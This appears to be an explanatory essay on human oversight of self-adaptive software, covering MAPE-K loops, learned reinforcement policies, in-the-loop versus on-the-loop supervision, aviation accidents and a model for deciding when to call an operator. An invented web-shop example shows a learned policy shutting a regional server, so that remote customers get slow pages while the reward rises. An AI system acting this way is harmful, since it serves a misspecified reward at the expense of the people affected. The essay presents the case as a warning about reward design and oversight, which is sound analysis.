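# Human oversight of software that learns how to adapt itself

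## How software adapts itself, and what changes when it learns the rules

Self-adaptive software monitors itself and its surroundings and changes its own settings or structure while it runs. For example, a cloud service can rent extra computers when traffic rises, and a sensor network can find new routes for its messages when a link fails. The operator, who is responsible for supervising the system, could in principle make each change by hand, but changes are needed too often and at all hours.

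For a long time, engineers wrote the rules for when and how software should change itself. More and more systems now learn those rules from data, so their changes follow rules that nobody wrote and perhaps nobody has read. Oversight means supervision by a person with the authority and practical ability to change what the system does. Learned rules make it harder to say which decisions that person should keep for ethical and safety reasons, and how much the software can take over before supervision becomes a formality.

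### Once round the loop

Researchers divide a self-adaptive system into a managed system, which does the useful work, and a managing system, which monitors and changes the managed system. In an online shop, for example, the servers that show products and take orders form the managed system, and a separate program that adds or removes servers is the managing system.

Most managing systems follow a standard design called the MAPE-K loop, in which they monitor, analyse, plan and execute using shared knowledge. The shop used here to explain the loop borrows from SWIM, a simulated web application that many researchers use to test their methods. According to *Context-Aware Proactive Self-Adaptation* (2026), SWIM can adapt by adding or removing servers and by adjusting a "dimmer" that controls how many pages include optional content, such as advertisements and recommendations, which takes computing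 time.

Suppose a sale begins and traffic doubles. The monitor collects response times and request counts and stores them in the knowledge, the pool of data and models that all four steps share. Pages now take 900 milliseconds on average, above the limit of 750 (both figures are from a worked example in *POLARIS*, by Pandey, Gupta and colleagues, 2025). The analyser detects this and considers the alternatives. The shop has two servers running and may run one, two or three; optional content can be on, reduced or off. These nine combinations, including the current one, are called the adaptation space. The analyser estimates the speed and cost of each, sometimes by running a simulation. The planner then picks one and works out the steps: start a third server, wait until it responds, and only then let the load balancer, which distributes requests, send customers to it. The executor carries out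 the steps, and the loop repeats as the monitor continues to collect data.

The adaptation policy is the rule the planner uses to pick an option from the adaptation space. It can be very simple. *Towards Better Adaptive Systems by Combining MAPE, Control Theory, and Machine Learning* (Weyns, Schmerl and colleagues, 2021) notes that in basic systems planning means choosing an action when some condition holds. Harder cases need a search through sequences of actions, because the owner wants several conflicting things, such as speed, reliability and a low bill.

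### The job that IBM left to people

In 2001 IBM warned that computing systems were becoming too complex for even skilled administrators to install, tune and repair. Its head of research, Paul Horn, proposed "autonomic computing" as a solution, naming it after the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heart rate and body temperature without conscious attention. In *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, Kephart and Chess (2003), also at IBM, turned the proposal into a research programme for systems that would configure, tune, repair and defend themselves. The paper described the monitor-analyse-plan-execute loop that the field still uses.

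Kephart and Chess expected people to supply the goals and hand over control to the software in stages. At first the software would only collect information for administrators. Later it would suggest actions, and as trust grew it would make the lower-level decisions itself, leaving people with fewer and more general ones. People would also handle problems the software could not fix itself. In one of their illustrations, an accounting system installs an upgrade, detects faulty output within minutes, goes back to the old version, works out which new module is to blame and sends a report to a human developer, who fixes the bug.

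Kephart and Chess wrote that automation would reduce human error overall but would "greatly magnify the consequences of any error humans do make in specifying goals". A goal affects the system through many small decisions, so it is hard to trace bad behaviour back to a badly stated goal. Even if the goal is to "maximise utility", somebody has to specify how much money a given gain in speed is worth. Kephart and Chess asked engineers to help people state goals correctly and to build systems that behave reasonably when the goals are wrong. The second task is much harder, because the software would need some standard of acceptable behaviour separate from the goals it was given.

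### A written rule and a learned policy

An engineer at the web shop might write a rule that adds a server if the average response time stays above 750 milliseconds for two minutes. Anyone can read that rule, ask the engineer why she chose two minutes, and predict what the shop's software will do tomorrow.

Reinforcement learning produces a policy in another way. The software tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and comes to prefer the actions that earned more. In Q-learning, a classic version, the software keeps a table with one number, Q(s,a), for every state s and every action a. The number estimates how much reward will follow, now and later, from taking action a in state s. After each action the software corrects the entry:

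Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the state the action led to, and max Q(s′,a′) is the highest table entry for any action available in that state. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones. The learning rate α sets how much a single experience changes the entry.

Say the shop has heavy traffic and two servers, and the managing system adds a third. The table held Q = 2 for that choice. The reward over the next few minutes is r = 5, and the best entry for the new state is 4. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the bracket is 5 + 0.9 × 4 − 2 = 6.6, and the new value is 2 + 0.1 × 6.6 = 2.66. If the same thing happened again, the entry would rise to about 3.25, and with more repetitions it would approach 8.6. Once the entry passes the one for "do nothing", the shop has a policy of adding a server in heavy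 traffic.

That policy may well match the engineer's rule, but a supervisor can find out less about it. The table reflects past outcomes but records no reasons, and it has no author to ask. In larger systems a neural network replaces the table, so the supervisor has no list of entries to read. Software that learns on a live system also discovers that an action is bad by taking it, and customers suffer the consequences.

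The reward also limits what the policy can take into account. In an invented example, a shop sends 5 percent of its pages to customers in a remote region, where a local server is expensive. The reward for each period is 10 times the share of pages that load within a second, minus the server bill. With the regional server running, every page is fast and the bill is 4, so the reward is 6. Without it, 95 percent of pages are fast and the bill is 3, so the reward is 6.5. The learner therefore shuts the server down, and customers in the region wait more than a second for every page.

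The reward of 6.5 does not reflect this unfairness. It would be the same if the slow pages were spread at random across all customers, a small nuisance that nobody would call discrimination. The reward can even rise as the harm continues. If two in five of the region's customers give up and leave, the share of slow pages falls to about 3 percent and the reward rises to about 6.7.

The owner could repair the reward by subtracting a penalty for the share of slow pages in the worst-served region. Any penalty weight above 0.5 would keep the server running, but traffic data can't settle whether the weight should be that high, because that depends on what the shop owes its remote customers. SWIM's own score also has no term for who gets the slow pages. It adds up revenue from pages with and without optional content and subtracts an amount for each server. An engineer could do the same damage with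 a written rule, such as "close the regional server when its traffic falls below 6 percent", but that rule would be in a file with the region's name on it, where a colleague could object before it ran.

### What learning does inside the loop

Researchers have used machine learning for more than choosing the action. *Applying Machine Learning in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Gheibi, Weyns and Quin, 2021) reviews 109 papers that used learning inside a MAPE-style loop and tested the result, and sorts them by the problem that the learning solved. The 109 came from 6,709 papers found in a search of the literature from January 2003 to May 2020.

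| What the learning was for | Papers |
|---|---|
| Updating or changing adaptation rules and policies | 36 |
| Predicting or analysing the use of resources | 23 |
| Keeping the system's models of itself and its surroundings up to date | 18 |
| Cutting down a large adaptation space | 16 |
| Detecting or predicting anomalies | 12 |
| Collecting knowledge that was missing at the start | 4 |

The review stops before language models reached the field, but its proportions are still instructive. In a third of the papers, the software learned or revised the policy itself, and reinforcement learning without a prior model of the system was the most common method. Learning supported the analysis step in 83 papers, planning in 57, monitoring in 23 and execution in one.

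More modest uses of learning, such as filtering configurations, also matter for oversight. A system with ten settings of three values each has 59,049 configurations, too many to analyse in the time available, so a learned filter discards most of them first. A person who later approves the plan sees only what the filter kept and has no way to notice what is missing. Gheibi and colleagues list as an open problem how such filtering affects the guarantees that formal analysis is supposed to give. They also found that most of the papers did not report the limitations of their own methods, and only 21 discussed open challenges.

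Language models have since been used in the same parts of the loop. *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveys work up to June 2024 and sorts it by part of the loop. In monitoring, language models turn messy log files into structured data and flag anomalies. In analysis and planning, they propose plans directly, develop them through debate among several models with different roles, or write the reward function for a reinforcement learner from a plain-language description. In execution, they translate commands into robot movements. They also draft models of the system and its environment for the loop's knowledge component.

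Much of this had yet to be put into practice when Li and colleagues wrote their survey. Of the 5,874 papers their search returned, three came from conferences on self-adaptive systems; the rest came from neighbouring fields such as robotics and software engineering. In one study of log analysis that they cite, an older language model detected anomalies poorly, with an average F1 score of 0.41 (a measure that falls with both misses and false alarms, where 1 is perfect). But six experienced engineers rated its explanations 4.42 out of 5 for usefulness and readability, which suggests that a good explanation is weak evidence of a good detection. Li and colleagues also warn of a "responsibility gap", in which it becomes harder to say whether the operator, the developer or anyone else is responsible for the software's decisions as they become more autonomous and opaque.

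Later systems use language models to plan. In POLARIS, the system behind the 900-millisecond example, a fixed rule handles the emergency by turning the dimmer down to 70 percent. A language model then looks up past episodes, uses a predictive model to test adding a server, and submits a plan, which a separate verifier accepts or rejects. Another component reviews the long-term record and revises the policies. On SWIM, POLARIS scored higher than the existing methods that Pandey and colleagues compared it with. None of its nine listed components is a person. As in Kephart and Chess's vision, people set the goals and hard limits, which are now written partly in English: keep the dimmer near full, use between one and three servers, answer within a second.

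Readable rules have partly returned by the same route. In *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Arya, Mora and colleagues, 2026), language models write short lists of rules for a simulated robot. One such rule permits any move that brings the robot closer to its goal and cannot make it slip into the path of a moving obstacle. Before each run, a program called a model checker calculates the probability that the list will meet each requirement on the new map. In the paper's running example, a stored list has a worst-case probability of 0.793 of reaching two goals in the right order. This is below the required 0.8, so the system rejects the list and the language model writes another with a probability of 0.822. On grid-shaped maps that were not used in writing the rules, about 90 percent of the checks succeeded, compared with at most 77 percent for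 the alternatives, which included reinforcement learning.

This improves on a table of numbers because a person can read the rules and the guarantee does not depend on trusting the language model. But the guarantee covers only the written requirements, so a checker would pass the policy that abandons the remote region unless the requirements included one about regions.

SelfEvolve, described in *Software Self-Extension with SelfEvolve* (2026), goes beyond choosing among existing options by generating new code for itself at run time when a user asks for a function it lacks. The paper lists as future work a full MAPE-K loop, which would let SelfEvolve start such changes unprompted, and checks by a human on the loop.

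### In the loop and on the loop

"Human on the loop" and "human in the loop" are each used with many meanings. Li and colleagues, for instance, classify collecting user preferences as "human on the loop", although users aren't supervising the software when it infers their preferences. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, offer a clearer test based on how the person's action affects the outcome. A human is in the loop if the process cannot produce its output without that person's contribution, and on the loop if the process produces its output by default but the person can prevent, change or override it. They compare the first position to a gate and the second to a switch.

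The web shop's operator is in the loop if a plan to add a server waits between the plan and execute steps until she approves it, and on the loop if the server starts after two minutes unless she objects. The two screens might look almost the same, but if she is at lunch, the server starts only in the second case. Baum and Laux point out that an older scale of automation levels treats the step from approval to veto as one more increment, although it gives the person a different kind of role.

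A person on the loop can act at different times. The operator may watch a dashboard and cancel a change before it takes effect. She may instead read the week's log on Friday and adjust the settings for the following week, which corrects the policy but not past decisions. Or she may set boundaries in advance, for example that every region keeps at least one server. In the MAPE-K loop, such a boundary is part of the knowledge and removes options from the adaptation space before planning begins. Baum and Laux count setting boundaries as supervision only if the person can later inspect how the system behaved and revise them. By that standard, the administrator of 2003, who sets high-level goals, is on the loop if she returns to check them and is otherwise just one of the system's designers.

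A compulsory sign-off puts a person in the loop even if she gives it carelessly, but Baum and Laux deny that this alone amounts to oversight. They define an overseer as someone who is prepared for the task and able to monitor and intervene so as to reduce risk substantially. Someone who clicks "approve" all day may neither monitor nor intervene, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes this more likely. One person can be both in the loop and an overseer, but then she is checking a process that she also helps to run.

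Putting a human on the loop does not guarantee effective oversight either. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 statistics students. Each tutor commented on at least five conversations a week. The lecturer wanted to establish the quality of the comments first, so the team used them only once to update the assistant. The tutors found the work repetitive and doubted that their comments mattered, and a redesigned interface did not remove the doubt. Eight tutors on one course are a small sample, but the difficulty is structural because the comments had almost no way to change the assistant's behaviour.

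In the invented shop, whether anyone notices the slow responses in the remote region depends on how the software is supervised. An operator who approves each change would see a single request to close an expensive server, with a forecast that the reward will rise, and would have little reason to refuse. Someone who reads the log on Friday would catch the problem only if the log listed response times by region, not just the average. A boundary set in advance would have prevented the problem if whoever set it had thought of regions.

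Speed limits these choices. Weyns and colleagues describe a cloud system whose MAPE loop makes decisions over minutes, which leaves time for a person to approve them. A car's emergency braking, one of Baum and Laux's examples, happens too fast for approval, so a person can only adjust its sensitivity beforehand. As software plans faster and learns more of its own policy, it makes more decisions that people can only influence in advance. This brings it closer to what the computer scientist Rogério de Lemos calls the point of no return, where people come to see human involvement as doing more harm than good.

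## The dispute over whether people should stay in the loop

*Human in the Loop* (de Lemos, 2020) presented the idea of a point of no return at SEAMS, the main symposium on self-adaptive software. *If a System is Learning to Self-adapt, Who's Teaching?* (Elkhatib and Elhabbash, 2021), presented at the same symposium, argued that the field's ultimate challenge is to keep people involved "just enough". These are position papers of three and two pages, respectively, and neither reports an experiment. Both rely on argument, and de Lemos also draws on three air crashes that official investigators also examined.

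### Why control loops push people out

Engineers build feedback controllers so that people no longer have to do the controlling. A thermostat, for instance, replaces someone who would watch a thermometer and turn a valve. De Lemos considers removing people the main goal of every such system, and he regards the MAPE-K loop as the software version of a feedback controller. He complains that researchers had never thoroughly debated removing people completely.

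He borrows his phrase from aviation, where it means the point in a flight after which an aircraft can no longer return to where it took off. For software, he uses it to mean the stage of technical maturity at which people see any human involvement as doing more harm than good. His example is a driver in an autonomous car who sees what looks like danger, brakes in the middle of a critical manoeuvre and causes a serious accident.

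The driver may have seen the road well, but she can't see the state of the software, and the same press on the brake can have different results in different configurations. She lacks what de Lemos calls configuration awareness, which is an operator's knowledge of the state the system has put itself into. He draws on the computer scientist John Rushby's analysis of how pilots work with automation. A pilot builds a mental model of the aircraft from training and manuals, and updates it from the instruments. Trouble starts when the instruments don't match reality, or when the model doesn't match the instruments.

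Self-adaptive software makes this harder because its configuration keeps changing. Suppose the web shop's software reconfigures itself forty times overnight, reaches a state it cannot handle and alerts the operator. She has to take over with no way to work out how the system got there. De Lemos argues that when software has enough of this "selfness", its state becomes too obscure for any human involvement.

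His second test for the point of no return is whether giving a driver the controls is riskier than removing her from the loop. The two tests can give different results because the first depends on what people perceive and the second on the actual risks. A company that wants to spend less on operators has a reason to perceive the harm early.

### What happened on the three flights

Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 with 228 people aboard. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), published by the French investigation agency BEA, describes the sequence. At 2:10:05, ice crystals probably blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The speed readings became inconsistent, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to "alternate law", a mode with fewer automatic protections.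 The two copilots made inputs that destabilised the flight path and did not connect the lost speed readings with the procedure for that problem. The captain, who had left the cockpit a few minutes earlier, returned about a minute and a half into the emergency. By then the aircraft had stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. Nobody in the cockpit diagnosed the stall, and the aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28.

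De Lemos describes the Air France Flight 447 accident as one fairly inexperienced pilot in "a fully automated cockpit" losing track of the aircraft's state and ignoring instruments that showed it. His source is a 2011 magazine article, published a year before the BEA's final report. The BEA describes failures by the whole crew and states that its investigations do not apportion blame. The cockpit was also much less automated than usual, because the autopilot had just disconnected, leaving poorly prepared pilots in control. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, neither copilot had training in flying the jet by hand at high altitude or with doubtful speed readings.

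The pilots may not have simply ignored their instruments. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the Flight Safety Foundation reports that the crew either took the warnings for false alarms or mistook the shaking of the airframe for a sign of flying too fast. The flight director, a display that shows where to steer, may have made things worse. AIN's *Final AF447 Report Suggests Pilot Slavishly Followed Flight Director Pitch-Up Commands* (2012) reports that investigators suspected the pilot was following it when he kept pulling the nose up. This could explain most of his inputs, but not all.

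So the crash fits configuration awareness only loosely, because the crew knew they had lost their speed readings but did not realize the aircraft was stalling. De Lemos mentions that crews of identical aircraft had coped with similar probe failures, which counts against any suggestion that people had become useless in this kind of emergency.

The Boeing 737 MAX is a much better case for him. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, about 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people aboard. The MAX had a program called MCAS that pushed the nose down when it rose too high, so that the aircraft would handle like earlier 737s. On this flight, MCAS relied on a single sensor with false readings and pushed the nose down when nothing was wrong, while the pilots fought against it. Indonesian investigators, quoted in PBS's *Inadequate training contributed to Boeing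 crash in Indonesia, report finds*, found that neither the flight manual nor the crew's training included information about MCAS.

The investigators' list of contributing factors, which the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives reproduces, starts with assumptions made during design and certification about how crews would respond to malfunctions. The safety case therefore depended on pilots acting as a safeguard, but the manual left out information they needed to do so.

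De Lemos goes too far when he writes that the MAX crashes were "no fault of the pilots". The final report on Lion Air 610 lists nine contributing factors. Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, summarises the report as treating Boeing as the catalyst for a disaster that also needed other causes. *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* (Creedy, 2019) includes maintenance problems and pilot errors among them. De Lemos also says that no training or manual helped in either crash. This is less convincing for the second crash, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, because four months earlier the American regulator had ordered airlines to add a procedure to the flight manual for a tail surface that moves by itself and forces the nose down.

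Neither aircraft system learned its behaviour; engineers specified in advance when the A330 would switch to alternate law and when MCAS would move the tail. Boeing could have described MCAS in the manual, because somebody at Boeing knew what it did. The developer of a learned policy may be unable to describe its behaviour in this way. That suggests configuration awareness will be harder to achieve with learning systems, but we can't tell from the crashes how much harder.

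### Maturity or design

The crashes are weak evidence that people should already have been out of the loop. With no pilots on Lion Air 610, MCAS would still have acted on the false reading. On Air France 447, the autopilot had disconnected after the speed readings failed, so it could not have been left in charge. In both cases people remained responsible for the aircraft without the knowledge or practice the job required. Manufacturers, airlines and regulators can change that, and the American order of November 2018 was a first attempt. Since rewriting a manual can help fix the problem, "point of no return" is a poor description of it.

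Technical maturity still matters, but so does the information the operator has. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 10 wrong. A badly informed operator catches 5 of the errors but overrules 10 correct decisions, which leaves 15 errors, more than the system would make alone. With a display that explains the current configuration, she might catch 8 errors and overrule only 2 correct decisions. That leaves 4 errors, although the system itself has not changed.

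If the system improves until it makes one error in 1,000 decisions, the operator again does more harm than good, because even if she catches that error, she still overrules 2 correct decisions. Better information can delay the point at which her oversight becomes harmful, but a system that keeps improving will eventually reach it unless her false alarms also fall. They may not, since supervision tends to weaken when there is little to do.

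This arithmetic treats all errors as equal. If the one she catches would have killed somebody and the two she causes each delay a web page, she should obviously stay in the loop. Most real comparisons are less obvious, and error rates alone can't settle them, because somebody has to decide how many delays are acceptable to avoid a given risk of death.

### Keeping people "just enough"

Elkhatib and Elhabbash agree with de Lemos that automation is pushing people out, and they cite his talk as evidence. They worry that the rush to machine learning will crowd out ethics, safety and values, which they think need human involvement. They cite the "automation paradox", in which human intervention becomes more critical as automation increases, whereas de Lemos expects it to become more harmful. Both could be right, because software that handles the routine cases leaves people with the rare and difficult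 ones, which they have practiced least.

Their table sorts methods by when the software has its adaptation space and its decision, the change it picks from that space.

| Available at design time | Available only at run time | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation space and decision | – | Rule-based automata, supervised learning |
| Adaptation space | Decision | Semi-supervised and unsupervised learning |
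| – | Adaptation space and decision | Reinforcement learning, neural networks |

Elkhatib and Elhabbash say that most research so far belongs in the top row, and they expect the bottom row to become the most popular. That would change what a reviewer can check before launch. If engineers fix both the options and the decisions, the reviewer can go through them all. If the software picks from a fixed list at run time, she can still remove the dangerous options. If the options themselves appear only at run time, she can examine only the process that will generate them.

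The methods column is less reliable. A neural network is a type of model, and engineers can train one by supervised learning too. Reinforcement learning often chooses from a list that an engineer wrote. The web shop's learner, for example, could only run one, two or three servers. SelfEvolve, which generates new code for itself while running, is a better example for the bottom row. The table is most useful as two questions to ask about any system, whatever method it uses.

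The rest of their paper is about how people and software exchange knowledge. They want better tools for developers, more shared practice among researchers, and a say for domain experts in a system's architecture as well as its user interface. They also give five reasons why software that adapts automatically still needs human input.

### Better detectors and rightful deciders

Two of the five reasons are about noticing problems. Elkhatib and Elhabbash argue that people should stay in the loop for early detection because machine learning still suffers from overfitting (learning quirks of the training data that don't hold elsewhere) and a lack of transparency, and humans are "still quicker and more effective" at spotting and fixing such problems. They also argue that people should monitor data quality. A driver can tell that the road markings in a poor rural area are too patchy for a self-driving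 car, and a factory manager knows that the workforce is on strike even when the assembly-line controller has no data about it.

These reasons depend on the state of technology. For the claim that humans are quicker, the paper cites a general article on machine learning from 2012 and a study of overfitting from 2018, which is weak support even for 2021. Someone could already connect the factory controller to the shift roster, and the strike example would no longer apply. If people are in the loop only because they detect faults better, the case for keeping them ends once a machine detects them better, and de Lemos's comparison of risks is the right test.

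Elkhatib and Elhabbash's fourth reason, "significant decisions", is different. Their examples are "the patient is pronounced dead" and "the enemy has attacked". They defend human judgement here because people are better at such decisions than the current generation of systems. This makes it another question of skill, which seems to me to give up the stronger argument.

Pronouncing someone dead and declaring that an enemy has attacked are decisions that legitimately belong to people, however accurate machines become. Pronouncing death includes a medical finding, which an instrument may well make more reliably than a doctor. But it also ends treatment and changes the legal position of a family, who can reasonably expect a person to answer for it. Declaring an attack may start a war, and a system that correctly identifies who fired has no authority to do that.

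The remaining two reasons involve both detecting problems and making decisions. Elkhatib and Elhabbash say that software cannot yet reason about "unmeasurables" such as ethics, equality and inclusivity. For example, the web shop's software can measure page speed by region, but it cannot determine what the shop owes its remote customers. They also want people to check regularly whether the system's goals are still valid and whether its models reflect those goals. Software could take over much of the checking of models, but choosing the goals belongs to the people who own the system or live with its effects.

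A human in the loop may still lack the legitimacy to decide for others. The shop's night operator has no mandate from customers in the remote region, and the owner profits from shutting down the server those customers use. In *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems*, Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026) object to current methods that fix ethics at design time, as a set of rules or a single ethical theory, because people's values differ and change. They call for the people affected to negotiate while the system runs.

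Legitimate authority also doesn't require a person to approve every decision. A hospital board can set the criteria for an alarm, let software apply them thousands of times, and revise them when families or doctors complain. Legitimacy is therefore a strong reason for people to decide goals, limits and serious individual cases, but a weak reason for them to approve each new server.

In an abstract in ACM SIGSOFT's *SEAMS '20* (2020), Danny Weyns of KU Leuven argues that the Code of Ethics the IEEE and ACM wrote for software engineers needs new principles for systems that make autonomous decisions, and he suggests an initial set. This matters for configuration awareness because engineers decide, long before any emergency, what an operator will be able to know. Leaving MCAS out of the manual was such a decision. A code can oblige engineers to document a component, but it can't keep an operator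 informed of which configuration the software has reached.

### What researchers and practitioners want

Researchers in the field are much more confident that systems can adapt than that anyone can guarantee the results. *Uncertainty in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Hezavehi, Weyns and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 51 of them, mostly at conferences in 2019 and a seminar in January 2020. Thirty-six (71 percent) thought that self-adaptive systems could cope with at least some unanticipated changes, but 44 (86 percent) named assurances, meaning evidence that a system will meet its goals, as an open challenge for safety-critical systems.

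Few respondents mentioned people. Seven comments concerned the human in the loop, including one about systems that work with humans "which have no clue what the system does and why". Three concerned ethics, including one that described some moral questions as "only to be answered by humans". The low numbers are weak evidence of indifference, because the questionnaire offered four challenges to tick and neither people nor ethics was among them. Respondents had to think of these topics themselves and write them in.

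Practitioners keep people involved more often than the research might suggest. *Self-Adaptation in Industry* (Weyns, Gerostathopoulos et al., 2022) surveyed 184 practitioners, 100 of whom had worked with self-adaptive systems. Of those 100, only 19 described most of their organisation's systems as fully automated, while 31 called them semi-automated and 47 reported a mixture.

Practitioners surveyed about how they came to trust these systems mentioned testing 58 times, monitoring and alerts at run time 27 times, human supervision 22 times and formal verification three times. The question gave testing and human supervision as examples, which probably raised both figures. Some practitioners saw supervision as temporary. One wrote "Human supervision until confident", and another described gradually reducing it after launch. Others feared losing manual control "for the sake of automation", or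 complained that people had become the bottleneck.

In these answers, the engineers mostly saw people as a way to catch faults. This is unsurprising, because the systems most often adapted by adding or removing computing capacity or by tuning settings, where a mistake usually wastes money or slows the system down. The survey offers little evidence of what the same engineers would want from software that makes decisions about patients or benefits.

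Twenty participants at SEAMS 2022 used an earlier batch of the answers, from 113 practitioners, to advise researchers on building realistic test systems. In the resulting paper, *Guidelines for Artifacts to Support Industry-Relevant Research on Self-Adaptation*, Weyns, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2022) conclude that industry wants humans on the loop, supervising changes without holding up each one. That is a plausible reading of the comments, but the questionnaire had no question that made practitioners choose between approving changes and supervising them.

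The symposium returned to the subject on 29 April 2025 with an hour-long panel on system boundaries, decisions and human roles. Four researchers opened the discussion, and audience members could join in. The announcement, SEAMS 2025's *Self-Adaptive Systems in the AI Era* (2025), lists questions about how language models should take part in adaptation decisions and how to integrate human roles, fairness, accountability and transparency. It gives no conclusions, so the panel is evidence only that the question was still open five years after de Lemos raised it. Elkhatib and Elhabbash had also left open the more practical question of when a system should request human input and how much it should ask of a person, given her expertise and state of mind.

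## Calculating when to call an operator: a monitoring system for renewable energy plants

In *Reasoning about Human Participation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2015), Cámara, Moreno and Garlan had already answered part of that question by estimating when software does better by asking a person to make a change than by making it alone. Their method considers the operator's training and stress, the time she needs, and the benefit if she succeeds. They applied it to a model of DCAS, the Data Acquisition and Control Service, which the company Critical Software built to collect readings from large networks of devices at wind and solar plants.

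### Two ways to add a processor node

In DCAS, computers called processor nodes request readings from devices such as the sensors on a wind tower and send them to a database. Each node runs several small polling programs. After a program requests data from a device, it can do nothing else until the device responds or a time limit passes. This waiting is the system's main bottleneck. DCAS can automatically poll slow devices less often or run more polling programs on a node. When new devices join the network and the existing nodes are full, DCAS needs another node.

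The software can switch on a preinstalled node and attach the new devices to it, but it cannot move devices that already belong to other nodes. A human operator can work out which devices should go on which node, move them, restart the nodes whose devices have changed, and deploy the new one, so the same hardware processes more requests. Cámara and colleagues put the gain at 150 extra requests per second when the operator adds the node and 80 when the software does. In both cases, the new node adds a dollar an hour to the running cost.

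The paper compares two strategies. The automatic one switches on a node and allows 10 seconds for the change to take effect. The manual-first one texts an operator which node to deploy. If some devices are still unattached after 50 seconds, the software switches on a node itself.

A utility function turns the results into one number:

utility = 0.8 × (requests per second ÷ maximum requests per second) + 0.2 × (1 − active nodes ÷ maximum nodes)

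The weights of 0.8 and 0.2 reflect the owner's view that performance matters more than cost. The score adds up over time, so a good node that arrives late can end up with a lower total than a mediocre one that arrives early.

### A formula for the operator

The model of the operator has three parts, which Cámara and colleagues adapted from research on computer security. Opportunity is a yes-or-no condition, and the software calls the operator only if she is on site and free. Willingness covers temporary influences on whether she will do the job. The model includes only stress, scored from 0 to 10, and sets willingness at (10 − stress) ÷ 10. Capability depends on her training, which is scored from 0 to 1. Capability is 1 if the training score is above 0.8, equals the score if it is between 0.4 and 0.8, and is a third of the score if it is below 0.4.

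The probability that an operator completes the task is her willingness multiplied by her capability. For example, an operator with training 0.9 and stress 2 has a capability of 1 and a willingness of 0.8, so her probability of completing the task is 0.8.

Some invented figures show how this probability determines whether to call her. Suppose a plant can handle at most 800 requests per second and has room for five nodes. Adding a node lowers the cost part of the score by 0.2 ÷ 5 = 0.04 at every time step. The performance part rises by 0.8 × 80 ÷ 800 = 0.08 if the software adds the node, for a net gain of 0.04, and by 0.15 if the operator adds it, for a net gain of 0.11.

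If the plant runs for 200 steps, the automatic node starts work after 10 steps and gains 190 × 0.04 = 7.6. The operator's node starts after 50 steps and gains 150 × 0.11 = 16.5. If the operator fails, the automatic node starts after 60 steps and gains 140 × 0.04 = 5.6. The expected gain from calling her first is therefore 16.5 times her chance of success plus 5.6 times her chance of failure.

| Training | Stress | Capability | Willingness | Chance of success | Expected gain if called first | Better choice (automatic earns 7.6) |
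|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 14.3 | Operator |
| 0.6 | 5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 8.9 | Operator |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 6.7 | Software |

At this plant, calling an operator is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 18 percent. The threshold is low because the system can fall back on automation after a failed call, losing only 2 points for the 50 steps spent waiting, while a successful call earns almost 9 points more than automation.

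### A game against the clock

Cámara and colleagues did the full comparison with a stochastic multiplayer game, a mathematical model in which players take turns and chance settles some of the outcomes. One player controls both the software and the operator and tries to raise the total utility, while the other, the environment, tries to lower it. PRISM-games, a model checker for such games, calculates the highest expected utility that the first player can guarantee whatever the second does. The researchers ran it for each combination of training and stress on a grid, over 200 time steps.

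The study models the plant and its environment as a game in which the environment's only move is to advance the clock. A game is a sensible model when the environment can do harm, for example by delaying the network just as the operator is restarting nodes. The researchers deliberately kept the environment simple and refer readers to their earlier work for more hostile opponents. The guarantee therefore holds only against an opponent that cannot interfere, and the calculation amounts to finding the best average result when chance decides whether the operator succeeds.

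The automatic strategy averaged 112.75 over the grid, and the manual-first strategy averaged 114.66. Choosing the better strategy in each state raised the average to 118.17. The operator was the better choice in 45 percent of states, but never when her training was below 0.4 or her stress was above 8.

The paper's figure of 7.94 percent overstates the improvement over automation, because it is based on the average difference between the better and the worse strategy in each state, which is 8.93 points. An owner who had always automated would gain only in the states where the operator is better, which would raise the average from 112.75 to 118.17, a gain of 5.42 points or 4.8 percent. An owner who had always called the operator first would gain 3.51 points. These two gains add up to 8.93, but no owner would get both, because nobody starts out using the worse strategy in every state.

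Calling the operator adds about 12 points on average in the 45 percent of states where she is the better choice, while calling her first loses only about 6 in the other 55 percent. The bar for calling her is therefore low in the real results, as it was in the invented plant. She is still sometimes the better choice at stress 8, where even a fully trained operator has only a 20 percent chance of success.

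### Where the numbers come from

The researchers did not measure any operators. They chose the formulas for willingness and capability to illustrate the method, and these formulas shape the results. An operator with training of 0.39 has a capability of 0.13, while one with 0.40 has a capability of 0.40, so a difference of 0.01 in training about triples her chance of success. Plants are unlikely to measure training that precisely. The finding that the system should never call poorly trained operators mostly follows from the formula's penalty for low training, as the paper more or less acknowledges.

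The 45 percent is also a share of the grid, which counts every combination of training and stress once. About two fifths of the grid has a training level below 0.4. At a plant that employs only people above that level, the operator would be the better choice in roughly three quarters of the remaining combinations. How often the system would call an operator in practice depends on how stressed the staff usually are, which the study doesn't estimate.

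The assumed times matter just as much. The paper calls manual deployment slow and demanding, yet the strategy gives the operator 50 seconds to read a text message, reassign devices, restart nodes and deploy a new one. Even a skilled person might need far longer. But 200 steps is also a short period to make up for the delay. If the invented plant ran for 2,000 steps with the same node, calling an operator with a 1.5 percent chance of success would be worthwhile, because the benefit of her better work would last long after the delay. The choice of period alone can therefore determine whether to call the operator.

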